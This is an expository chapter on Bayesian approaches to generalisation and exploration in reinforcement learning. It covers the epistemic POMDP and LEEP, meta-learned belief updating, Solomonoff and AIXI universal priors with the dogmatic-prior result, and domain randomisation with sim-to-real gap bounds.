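The counts can grow without limit, so the Bayes-adaptive MDP has infinitely many states even when the original MDP has only three. A planner can solve it exactly for a limited number of steps, but *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps. Exact solutions exist for only a few simple classes of problem, so all practical methods are approximations.

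### A belief over whole families of environments

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) applies the same idea to an agent that trains in some contexts and then has to act in others. Its example is a robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. The robot can find them by looking through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or by reading a hand-drawn map at the entrance. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading maps earns the higher return there. In a new zoo, however, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows instead.

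The map shows where the otters are, so the robot sees the full state, and by the usual definition nothing is hidden. But the robot has not seen enough maps to know what every map means. Ghosh and colleagues treat this gap in its knowledge as a hidden part of the state. The construction has four steps:

1. Choose a prior $\mathcal P(M)$ in which each candidate $M$ is a whole contextual MDP, with all the zoos in it.
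2. Use the data $D$ from the training contexts to compute the posterior $\mathcal P(M\mid D)$. The remaining candidates agree about the training zoos but may disagree about what the map means in a new one.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one candidate from the posterior, and draw a starting state (including the context) from that candidate.
4. Let the agent act in this candidate until the episode ends. It sees the state and the context, but not which candidate it is in.

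The result is the epistemic POMDP. "Epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training contexts would reduce it. Writing $J_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in candidate $M$, the value of a policy in the epistemic POMDP is

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{M\sim\mathcal P(M\mid D)}\bigl[J_M(\pi)\bigr].$$

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected test return given the training data, if the real environment was drawn from the prior. Under that assumption, the probability that the real environment is $M$, given the data, is $\mathcal P(M\mid D)$, and the POMDP weights environments by these probabilities. So the policy with the highest value in the epistemic POMDP also has the highest expected test return.

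In the two-door example from the previous section, a coin toss decided the winning door in each level, so the posterior for a new level is 50:50 however many levels the agent trained on. If the agent may try again after opening an empty door, it should open the other one. Training on 200 known levels gives it no reason to learn this, because once it has learned the winning door in each of them, it never opens an empty one there.

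Most work on Bayesian reinforcement learning concerns an agent that learns in one environment over a long time. In the epistemic POMDP, only a single test episode counts, so gathering information is worthwhile only if the agent can use it before the episode ends. The epistemic POMDP also differs from a CMDP with a hidden context, such as the unknown friction of a floor. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), the real environment with hidden contexts is itself a distribution over MDPs, whereas the epistemic POMDP assumes a single real environment that the agent does not fully know.

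### The repeated-guess task

Ghosh and colleagues tested their account by turning image classification into a reinforcement-learning problem. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten labels is right. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent has to guess again for the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total.

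Ghosh and colleagues used DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action and picks the one with the highest value, to train an agent on 10,000 pictures. The agent always gives the same picture the same label, so when it mislabels a new picture, it repeats the mistake until time runs out. The researchers compared it with one agent that guesses at random after its first mistake and another that tries the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN agent did worst on new ones.

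For example, suppose that, given the training data, a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36. An agent with memory should guess "shirt" first and then "coat" if that is wrong, making 0.36 wrong guesses on average.

An agent without memory faces the same picture with the same information each time, so it can only choose fixed probabilities. If it guesses label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, and $p(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is correct, its expected number of wrong guesses is

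$$\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{1}{\pi(y)}-1\right).$$

Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy has $\pi(y)$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the agent should guess "shirt" with probability 4/7 and "coat" with probability 3/7.

| Policy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Try "shirt", then "coat" | 0.36 |
| Guess in proportion to the square roots (4/7 and 3/7) | 0.96 |
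| Guess in proportion to the probabilities (0.64 and 0.36) | 1 |
| Guess each label half the time | 1 |
| Always say "shirt", with a limit of 20 guesses | 7.2 |
| Always say "shirt", with no limit | Infinite |

In ordinary classification the agent gets one guess, and the best policy is to always guess "shirt", which is wrong 36% of the time. When the agent has to keep guessing, that policy is the worst in the table. Ghosh and colleagues think this makes generalisation harder in reinforcement learning than in classification, because an agent that generalises imperfectly must also behave sensibly after a mistake.

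### Why solving the likely environments isn't enough

Standard algorithms find a policy that is optimal in some MDP, usually the one defined by the training data. Ghosh and colleagues give small examples in which any such policy does badly. In one, an agent can stay in its current state for a reward of 0 or switch to another state. Switching gives a reward of 1 in environment A and $-c$ in environment B. If B has probability 5% and $c=30$, always switching is the best policy with 95% probability, yet its expected reward is $0.95-1.5=-0.55$ per step. An agent that acts at random loses half as much, and one that always stays loses nothing.

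Another example has two ways to switch. The first gives a reward of 1 in environment A and −2 in B, the second does the reverse, and the two environments are equally likely. Without memory, the best policy is always to stay, for a return of 0, although staying is optimal in neither environment. An agent that remembers its rewards can try one switch, with an expected reward of −0.5, learn which environment it is in, and get 1 at every step from then on. With $\gamma=0.9$, its expected return is $-0.5+9=8.5$.

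Because randomness helps an agent without memory, many algorithms encourage it everywhere with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over several actions. In special cases, the bonus can be exactly right. In the two-label task, if the correct-label probabilities were already available, one could train an agent in a substitute problem where guessing "shirt" gives a reward of $\ln 0.8$, guessing "coat" gives $\ln 0.6$, and either guess ends the episode. The reward plus the entropy is then highest when the agent guesses "shirt" and "coat" in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, as it should.

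An ordinary bonus has the same weight whether or not the agent is certain. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that descends a tree, turning left or right at each level. The goal is at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row, with equal probability, and after a miss the agent starts again at the top. The best policy without memory picks a direction at random at the top and keeps going that way, which reaches the goal in half of all descents. An agent that also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at every lower level succeeds in about 19% of descents when there are ten turns, and in 0.3% when there are fifty. A deterministic agent always goes to the same place, so it never reaches the goal if the goal is at the other end. The agent needs randomness only at the top of the tree, where it doesn't know which way to turn.

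### LEEP

When observations are images, no one can write down the posterior over whole CMDPs, let alone plan with it. Ghosh and colleagues propose a rough substitute called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP).

1. From the training levels, draw $n$ new sets of the same size with replacement, a procedure statisticians call bootstrapping. Some levels appear several times in a set and others not at all. With 200 levels, each set contains about 127 different ones.
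2. Treat each set as one sample from the posterior and train a separate policy $\pi_i$ on it.
3. Combine the policies by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of them gives it, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_i\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_i\pi_i(a'\mid s)}.$$

4. During training, penalise each policy for differing from the combined one. The penalty is $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
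5. Use the combined policy in the test.

If two policies give "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, the combination does too. If one gives "left" 0.9 and the other gives "right" 0.8, the combination goes left with probability 0.53 and right with probability 0.47. The agent therefore acts more randomly where the policies disagree, as the tree example requires. Taking the maximum instead of the average keeps an action available as long as one policy gives it a high probability.

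Ghosh and colleagues justify the penalty by proving that the combined policy's average return over the sampled CMDPs is at least the members' average return minus a term that grows with their disagreement. If the penalty's weight is large enough, maximising this bound gives the best memoryless policy for the samples. With four members, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem requires a weight of about 3,500, but the experiments used a weight of 1 and a slightly different measure of disagreement. The theorem therefore motivates the algorithm but doesn't guarantee that it works.

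The experiments used four Procgen games in which earlier agents had large generalisation gaps: Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball. They followed the usual protocol of 200 training levels, at the easy difficulty setting. LEEP had four members, each trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The baseline was a single PPO agent with an entropy bonus and the same total amount of practice. Ghosh and colleagues plot the results as curves, and *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) gives the average test returns after 25 million steps.

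| Agent | Maze | Heist | BigFish | Dodgeball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.11 | 2.84 | 3.89 | 1.68 |
| PPO with memory of the episode | 5.25 | 2.83 | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| LEEP | 6.53 | 3.73 | 4.16 | 1.69 |

The gain is clear in Maze and fairly clear in Heist. In BigFish the averages are close, but the PPO results varied about four times as much from run to run. Ghosh and colleagues also claim a significant gain in Dodgeball, but the scores are tied at 25 million steps, so any advantage must have appeared at another point in training.

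With only 50 training levels in Maze, the PPO agent's test return fell during training and ended below that of a random agent. LEEP avoided this decline. An agent that has memorised 50 mazes apparently keeps taking the same wrong action with confidence in a new maze, as the DQN agent does with an unfamiliar picture.

Several variations help show which parts of LEEP matter. Four policies trained without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, and averaging the members' probabilities worked worse than taking the maximum. Distral, an older method for training linked policies on several tasks, sped up training but did not improve generalisation in the same way. In Maze, the score rose from 5.11 with one member to 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight, although larger ensembles also need more practice in total. In Heist, results were roughly consistent for penalty weights between 0.1 and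 10, but in Dodgeball a weight of 0.1 scored 0.78, less than half the score for a weight of 1. Rahme's description of the results as roughly consistent across this range therefore fits Heist but not Dodgeball.

For the middle row of the table, Rahme added a recurrent network that predicts the training level from the episode so far, and gave its output to the policy. The predictions were more than 99% accurate, yet the agent generalised no better than ordinary PPO. In training, the image on the screen already shows which level is being played, so the agent gains nothing from memory and does not learn to use it. An agent learns to adapt only if its training includes situations in which it is uncertain.

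LEEP has no memory, so at best it approximates the 0.96 in the table of guesses, not the 0.36. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of samples approximates the posterior only crudely, and that better approximations may be hard to scale. Bootstrapping also only resamples the training levels, so no sample describes a level that behaves unlike the ones the agent has seen. The ensemble members' disagreement about new levels comes from how their networks happen to generalise, and it may not match a reasonable posterior.

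### Learning to update beliefs from many tasks

When a designer can generate as many environments as needed, an agent can learn to handle uncertainty through meta-reinforcement learning, which trains it across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. In RL², each training episode uses a task drawn from a distribution. A recurrent network chooses each action based on the observations, actions and rewards so far, and training adjusts the network to maximise the average return over tasks.

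The agent's history contains everything needed to compute the belief, and the policy with the highest average return over the task distribution is by definition Bayes-optimal for that distribution. If training finds that policy, the network must act as though it updated a belief with the task distribution as its prior, even though no one programmed Bayes' rule into it. In the road example, the designer would generate icy mornings 30% of the time, and the network should learn to probe first and then act on the reading.

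VariBAD represents the belief explicitly. An encoder network turns the history into a probability distribution over a hidden description of the task, and the policy receives this distribution as an input. Training makes the description useful for predicting rewards and next states. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) mentions two difficulties with this approach: the amortisation gap, where a single encoder for all tasks gives less accurate beliefs than a separate calculation for each task would, and posterior collapse, where the encoder produces nearly the same belief whatever the data.

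In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) tested how close such agents come to the exact solution. They chose six kinds of task small enough to compute the Bayes-optimal policy, and compared RL² with an agent that, like VariBAD, learns its beliefs by predicting what comes next. Both agents came close to the Bayes-optimal return on simple choices between two uncertain payoffs and on easier versions of the tiger problem. Only the predictive agent came close in the hardest version, where the tiger moves and listening is unreliable.

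RL² failed most clearly in a task with eleven options. One of the first ten gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives at most 1, but the amount identifies the good option, so a reward of 0.3 means option three is the good one. Choosing the eleventh option first loses about 4.5 in reward compared with going straight to the good option, while searching one option at a time loses 18 on average. The predictive agent learned to choose the eleventh option first and then use what it revealed. RL² also learned to choose it, but did not use the information consistently. It was trained on reward alone, and choosing the eleventh option brings no extra reward until the agent has also learned to use the information.

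Kuo and colleagues also found that even where RL² acted almost optimally, its internal states matched the exact beliefs less closely than the predictive agent's did. An agent can therefore behave correctly on its training distribution without having a good general method for updating beliefs. All these tasks are small by design, so the results do not establish how closely meta-learned agents approach the optimum in larger problems, where no one can compute it.

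Meta-reinforcement learning alone doesn't solve the epistemic POMDP, because it needs environments that differ in the ways the agent is uncertain about. For the zoo robot, this means drawing whole families of zoos in which the same map has different meanings, but 200 real training zoos provide only one meaning for each map.

### When the prior is wrong

If the real environment was not drawn from the prior, a policy's value in the epistemic POMDP is only the return the designer expects, and the test return can be anything. In the road example, if the probability of ice is wrong by $\delta$, the predicted return is wrong by $10\delta$ for the short road, by $4\delta$ for probing and not at all for the long road. A driver who thinks the probability of ice is 30% when it is actually 60% expects a return of 7.8 from probing but gets 6.6 on average.

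That driver still has the right policy, since probing is best whenever the probability of ice is between 17% and 75%. Gathering information makes the agent less dependent on its prior, but only if the prior is uncertain enough for the agent to probe. A driver who puts the probability of ice at 10% takes the short road without probing and doesn't find out in time that the estimate is wrong.

Enough evidence can correct a wrong prior. Suppose the car has a free ice warning that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and the driver should choose the long road once the probability of ice passes 40%. With a prior of 30%, one warning raises the probability to 79%. With a prior of 1%, one warning raises it to only 8% and a second to 45%, so the driver needs two. With a prior of zero, warnings have no effect, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior and any multiple of zero is zero. Needing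 a second warning hardly matters over a long life in one environment, but in a single test episode the second warning may come too late.

A meta-learned agent's prior is the distribution that generated its training tasks. *VariBASed* (2026) stresses that this distribution is distinct from the designer's actual prior over environments. If a designer thinks ice has a 30% probability but, for convenience, includes it in half the training tasks, the agent learns to act as if the probability were 50%. When the agent meets a task that the training distribution could not have produced, its behaviour depends on how the network generalises and is not guaranteed to resemble Bayesian inference.

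Kuo and colleagues ran a small test of this kind of mismatch. They trained agents on a moving-tiger problem in which listening was right 70% of the time, then tested them without further training when listening was right 80% of the time. The predictive agent averaged −15.9, close to the best possible return, while RL² averaged −25.6. More accurate listening should make the task easier, so RL² lost return because what it had learned was too specific to 70% accuracy. The test covers only one mild, favourable change, but it suggests that two agents with the same training distribution can differ a lot in how well they perform when that distribution is wrong.

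A designer who can't rule out unexpected environments could use a prior that gives some probability to every computable environment and more to simpler ones. A designer who thinks the probabilities are only roughly right could instead plan for a set of distributions close to them.

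## Universal priors over all computable environments

A designer who doesn't want to favour any environment might make them all equally likely. That prior makes learning impossible.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose an agent predicts 100 bits, one at a time, seeing each bit after predicting it and receiving a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If all $2^{100}$ possible sequences are equally likely and the agent has seen 99 zeros, two sequences remain, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1, so the last bit is still 0 with probability one half. Every policy therefore has an expected return of 50, whether it continues the pattern, predicts the opposite or guesses at random.

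This is a simple no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved similar results for learning from labelled examples in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) restates one of them as the claim that every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 if all learning situations are equally likely.

Most of the sequences in that average have no pattern. Fewer than one in 500 is the output of a program at least ten bits shorter than the sequence. A designer who uses a uniform prior is therefore almost certain that the environment is noise, so the prior is not neutral. Few people believe that the real world is noise. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), ask whether someone who has only ever seen black ravens really thinks the next one is equally likely to be white.

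For optimisation, where an algorithm searches for the best input to a function, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which all algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of functions in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. The functions must be equally likely, and the set must be closed under permutation. If such a set contains a smooth hill, it also contains every function made by shuffling the hill's heights among the inputs. Igel and Toussaint conclude that practical problem classes are unlikely to satisfy this condition. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) also argues that real problems share a lot of structure, and that neural networks happen to suit it.

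The theorems show that learning can work only if the prior favours some environments, but they don't rule out general learning methods.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) covers a stricter kind of result, which involves no averaging and says that every learner fails on some task that another learner can learn. If the learner is a computer program that predicts bits, one such task is the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its prediction. Another program can generate this sequence by running the learner, so no computable learner can succeed in every computable environment.

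### Weighting environments by simplicity

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers everything a computer can generate and favours what is simple. It requires a reference machine, which is a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ of an environment $\nu$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on this machine. The environment's weight is

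$$w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) describes an equivalent way to produce the prior. A fair coin toss determines each bit of a program, which is then run. A particular program of $\ell$ bits has probability $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the probability. These probabilities add up to at most 1 because no complete program is the beginning of another.

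The prior guarantees a limit on prediction errors. Suppose a program of $N$ bits generates a fixed sequence, and the predictor always chooses the bit that has more weight among the programs still consistent with the data. Each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below $2^{-N}$, the weight of the true program, so the predictor makes at most $N$ errors however long the sequence is. For random sequences, Solomonoff proved a similar bound on the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. If a program of $K$ bits computes the true probabilities, the expected sum of these squared errors over all time is at most $K\ln 2$, or about 69 for a 100-bit program.

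Changing the reference machine changes program lengths by at most a constant. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs using a compiler, which adds a fixed number of bits to each program. If the compiler takes 1,000 bits, changing the machine adds at most 1,000 to the bound on errors. That hardly matters over a billion predictions, but in an episode of 500 steps the bound is useless, because no predictor can make more than 500 errors.

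The other limitation is that no program can compute these predictions exactly. If one could, the sequence of opposite bits would defeat it.

### AIXI and a score for policies

Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. In his version, an environment is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, which may depend on the whole history. Hutter's agent, AIXI, chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under the universal prior, which it updates by Bayes' rule. It is Bayes-optimal in the same sense as the driver who probes the road, but its prior includes every computable environment instead of two.

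Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to score policies. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's expected return in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With only three environments, the calculation looks like this:

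| Shortest program | Weight | Value of policy A | Value of policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Score | | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Policy A wins because it does well in the simplest environment, even though B's unweighted average is much higher. On another reference machine, the first environment might need five bits and the last only two. Policy A would then score 0.10 and B 0.36.

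A difference of a few bits in program length can also change the best policy in the road example. If the program for an icy road is one bit longer than the one for a dry road, the probability of ice is one third and the driver should probe. If it is three bits longer, the probability is one ninth and the short road is best. If it is two bits shorter, the probability is four fifths and the driver should take the long road.

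Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a computer can only approach the score in the limit, so the score is hard to turn into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, as a reason to give simpler environments more weight.

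### How a bad reference machine controls the agent

One might hope that AIXI has a guarantee like the one for prediction, so that a poor choice of machine costs it only a limited amount. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that it doesn't. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any policy:

1. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however silly, and a small number $\varepsilon$.
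2. Define an environment that behaves exactly like the original universal mixture (the weighted average of all computable environments) for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent deviates, the rewards drop to zero for ever.
3. Build a new prior that gives this punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$.

The new prior is still universal, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ on the punishing environment and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ on the original mixture. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent is 91% sure that it will be punished if it deviates from $\pi$. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.09, even if it would lead to the maximum reward in the original mixture. The agent sticks to $\pi$ whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing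 so.

Experience doesn't correct this belief. The punishing environment and the original mixture predict the same observations as long as the agent follows $\pi$, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. The agent could distinguish them only by deviating from $\pi$, which it never does. A predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. The driver who puts the probability of ice at 10% makes the same kind of mistake by taking the short road without checking.

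Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ predicts every third bit correctly, its average reward is 1/3, which is enough to keep the agent following $\pi$. The agent then does worse than random guessing, which would average 1/2.

A second construction, the indifference prior, applies when the agent cares only about its first $m$ steps. With two possible actions, the first $m$ bits of every program determine which of the agent's actions the machine reverses. Those bits are random under the prior, so the agent's actions have no effect on what it expects to receive, and every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third bad prior, which stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

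These results show that Legg and Hutter's score also depends on the choice of machine. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

### Replies to the construction

One objection is that these machines are unnatural, since their designer built a particular policy or lifetime into them. Leike and Hutter agree, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to derive one in 2010 by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate each other, and found that the weights never settle. Another option is to accept only machines with short compilers to and from a standard one, but then the designer has to choose the standard. A short compiler in one direction isn't enough, because the dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon=0.1$ needs only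 four extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

A more practical response is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling). In the example above, an agent that sampled from its belief would ignore the threat of punishment in about one draw in eleven. If it then deviated and received a reward, it would know it was not in the punishing environment. Lattimore's BayesExp, which also adds exploration, approaches the best achievable value on average over time, whichever machine defines its prior.

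Sometimes the punishment is real, and Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Its guarantee also compares the agent with the best it can do from its current situation, so an agent caught in an inescapable trap can still satisfy it.

The Bayes-optimal agent needs no such help in ergodic MDPs, roughly those where no mistake is permanent. Its value converges to the optimum in these problems if it looks further and further ahead over time. An agent with a fixed discount factor doesn't, so this exception doesn't cover the usual setting of reinforcement learning.

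### Training networks on random programs

The universal prior can't be computed, so researchers approximate it by training networks on the output of random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues limited each program to 1,000 steps and 256 output symbols, and trained several kinds of network to predict the next symbol. With unlimited data and a network able to represent Solomonoff's predictor, raising these limits would make the network converge to that predictor.

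Larger networks predicted better, and all the networks beat a loose bound calculated from the programs that generated the data. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings, transformers trained on random programs showed a small gain in accuracy, slightly more than chance would explain. Grau-Moya and colleagues also warn that random programs may not resemble the tasks people care about. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that good predictions don't show that a network weights programs by $2^{-\ell}$.

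Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, drawing programs from any computable distribution that gives every program a positive chance produces the same prior as coin tosses on some other universal machine. A better distribution yielded 137 times as many interesting programs in their language. But a designer who adjusts the distribution is therefore choosing a reference machine, and universality barely restricts that choice.

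In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), Bloem found that networks trained on data generated by random computation predicted unfamiliar sequences better the larger they were, and learned faster when he then trained them on real data.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed universal prior with a generator that learns which programs to write. The generator is rewarded for programs that keep teaching a second network in the direction it has recently been learning. Both methods can produce every program in the language, but the fixed prior improved much more slowly with more computing. Cowsik and colleagues searched 164 million random programs for five families of simple mathematical sequences and found only the arithmetic ones, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The learned generator had produced all five by round 512.

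The networks trained with the learned generator also solved tasks from examples in their input, while those trained on the fixed prior showed little sign of this. A hand-designed generator based on grammars was better still on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the results may differ for larger networks.

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to execute random programs step by step. It could then execute programs written by people, including binary multiplication. This is an easier problem than Solomonoff's because the network is given the program and doesn't have to infer it. None of these experiments trained an agent to act, so they don't address the problem of the dogmatic prior.

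### Choosing a training distribution

Including environments that will probably never occur makes predictions only slightly worse. Suppose a designer draws 90% of training sequences from a chosen distribution and 10% from random programs. On a sequence from the chosen distribution, the total log loss of an exact Bayesian predictor for this mixture is at most $\log_2(1/0.9)\approx0.15$ bits higher than that of a predictor based on the chosen distribution alone.

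Trained networks only approximate the exact predictor, however, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that their errors can be much larger in environments with low prior weight. Suppose a network's training loss is 0.01 bits per sequence above the minimum. Averaged over the training prior, its total squared prediction error exceeds the exact predictor's by at most 0.007. But in an environment with a weight of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the bound on the total error rises from about 14 for the exact predictor to about 11,500 for the network. This is because the network can predict badly after an opening that is rare in training without raising the training loss much, and some environments always begin with that opening. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order are possible for infinitely many environments.

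Their bounds also support giving important environments more weight. If a family of environments makes up one thousandth of the training prior, a network with the same excess loss of 0.01 bits may have a total error up to about 28 higher than that of a predictor designed for that family. Raising the family's share to 10% lowers this figure to about 3. The figure for the original distribution, which keeps the other 90%, is about 0.2. Changing the reference machine can have a far larger effect. If the two machines' program lengths differ by up to ten bits, the training error's contribution to the bound can grow by a factor of about a million.

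A universal prior is therefore a good argument for a broad training distribution, but it doesn't determine how often each environment should appear. Even a 100-bit program for a flooded road would come up about once in $10^{30}$ random draws. A designer who wants the agent to practise on flooded roads has to put them into the simulator.

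## Domain randomisation: a chosen distribution over simulators

A designer who adds flooded roads to a simulator also has to decide how often they appear. Domain randomisation is the standard way to build such decisions into training. The designer chooses a distribution over the simulator's settings, and the agent trains with new settings drawn from it in every episode. The method is most common in robotics.

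### The procedure

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, describe how engineers usually apply it:

1. Build a simulator of the robot and its surroundings, and calibrate it against the real system.
2. Choose which settings to vary and a distribution for each, often uniform over a range.
3. At the start of each episode, draw new settings and keep them until the episode ends.
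4. Train a policy, often a network with memory, to maximise the average return over the draws.
5. Use the policy on the real system without further training.

If $\xi$ stands for the settings, $\nu$ for their distribution and $G_\xi(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under settings $\xi$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\nu}\bigl[G_\xi(\pi)\bigr].$$

This is a contextual MDP whose context is $\xi$, which the agent usually cannot observe.

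*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists the usual physical settings to randomise: mass and its distribution, friction, motor strength and delay, sensor noise, and external pushes. For robots that rely on cameras, designers also vary textures, lighting and camera position. If these vary enough in training, the network may process the real scene as one more variation.

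In 2016, Sadeghi and Levine had an early success with domain randomisation, training vision-based quadrotor controllers on rendered images alone. According to *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026), Tobin and colleagues popularised the method for perception in 2017, and Peng and colleagues did so for physical dynamics in 2018.

A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) reported in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that models trained only in simulation could control a five-fingered hand at OpenAI to solve the cube. They introduced automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of a simulator setting once the policy performs well enough within the current range. The networks with memory also showed signs of learning about their environment during an episode.

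### The best policy on average

Chen and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the method. The simulator is a set of MDPs with the same states, actions and rewards but different transitions. Each episode uses one of them, drawn uniformly at random, and the agent is not told which. This is a latent MDP, a special case of the POMDP. They assume that one MDP in the set exactly matches the real environment, and that training finds the policy with the highest average return. That policy may use the whole history, since memory lets the agent infer which MDP it is in.

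They measure success by the simulation-to-reality gap, which is the policy's optimality gap in the real environment (the best achievable return minus the policy's return). In the road example, suppose the designer makes half of the simulated roads icy.

| Policy | Average return in training | Gap if the real road is dry | Gap if the real road is icy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short road | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Long road | 6 | 4 | 0 |
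| Probe, then take the better road | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Training leads the agent to probe. If the real road is always dry, the agent loses 1 per trip compared with a driver who knew that. An agent that cannot probe, or cannot remember the result, chooses the long road and loses 4 per trip, because averaging over simulators makes it too cautious for the real road.

### How the gap grows with the length of an episode

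The driver loses 1 by probing, however long the trip is. Chen and colleagues ask when something similar holds in general. In their setting, an episode lasts $H$ steps and the rewards limit any policy's gap to at most $H$. They study how the gap grows as $H$ increases.

| Set of simulators | Gap of the best average policy |
|---|---|
| Finite, and any two differ clearly somewhere | At most of order $\log^3 H$ |
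| Finite, possibly with near-duplicates | At most about $\sqrt H$ |
| Infinite, but smooth around the real environment | At most about $\sqrt H$ |
| Some states cannot be reached from others | Can be proportional to $H$ |

The upper bounds in the first three rows require that the agent can get from any state to any other within an expected $D$ steps. Suppose a robot has to enter one of two corridors. One gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives nothing, and which one gives the reward depends on the simulator. If the robot can walk back from the wrong corridor in 20 steps, it loses little more than 20 in reward, even in an episode of a million steps. If the doors lock behind it, every policy loses about half of the total reward or more in at least one of the simulators. Memory and randomisation can't prevent this, because the robot finds out which corridor gives the reward only after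 the doors have locked.

The logarithm in the first row arises because evidence is noisy. An agent that mistakes one simulator for another could lose up to $H$ in reward, so it should repeat its tests until the probability of a mistake is around $1/H$. Each extra test reduces that probability by a roughly constant factor, so the number of tests grows with $\log H$. The logarithm is cubed because of a loose step in the proof. *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) tightens that step and obtains a single logarithm.

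When simulators are nearly identical, the agent may never find out which one it is in. Suppose two actions differ in average reward by $\delta$ per step, and the simulators disagree about which is better. Telling the simulators apart takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ tries. If $\delta$ is about $1/\sqrt H$, this takes the whole episode, and choosing the worse action throughout loses $\delta H=\sqrt H$ in total reward. A larger difference would be easier to detect, and a smaller one would matter less. Chen and colleagues prove that for every policy there is a set of simulators and a real environment for which the gap is at least of order $\sqrt H$, so no other training method could reduce the worst-case gap below this order.

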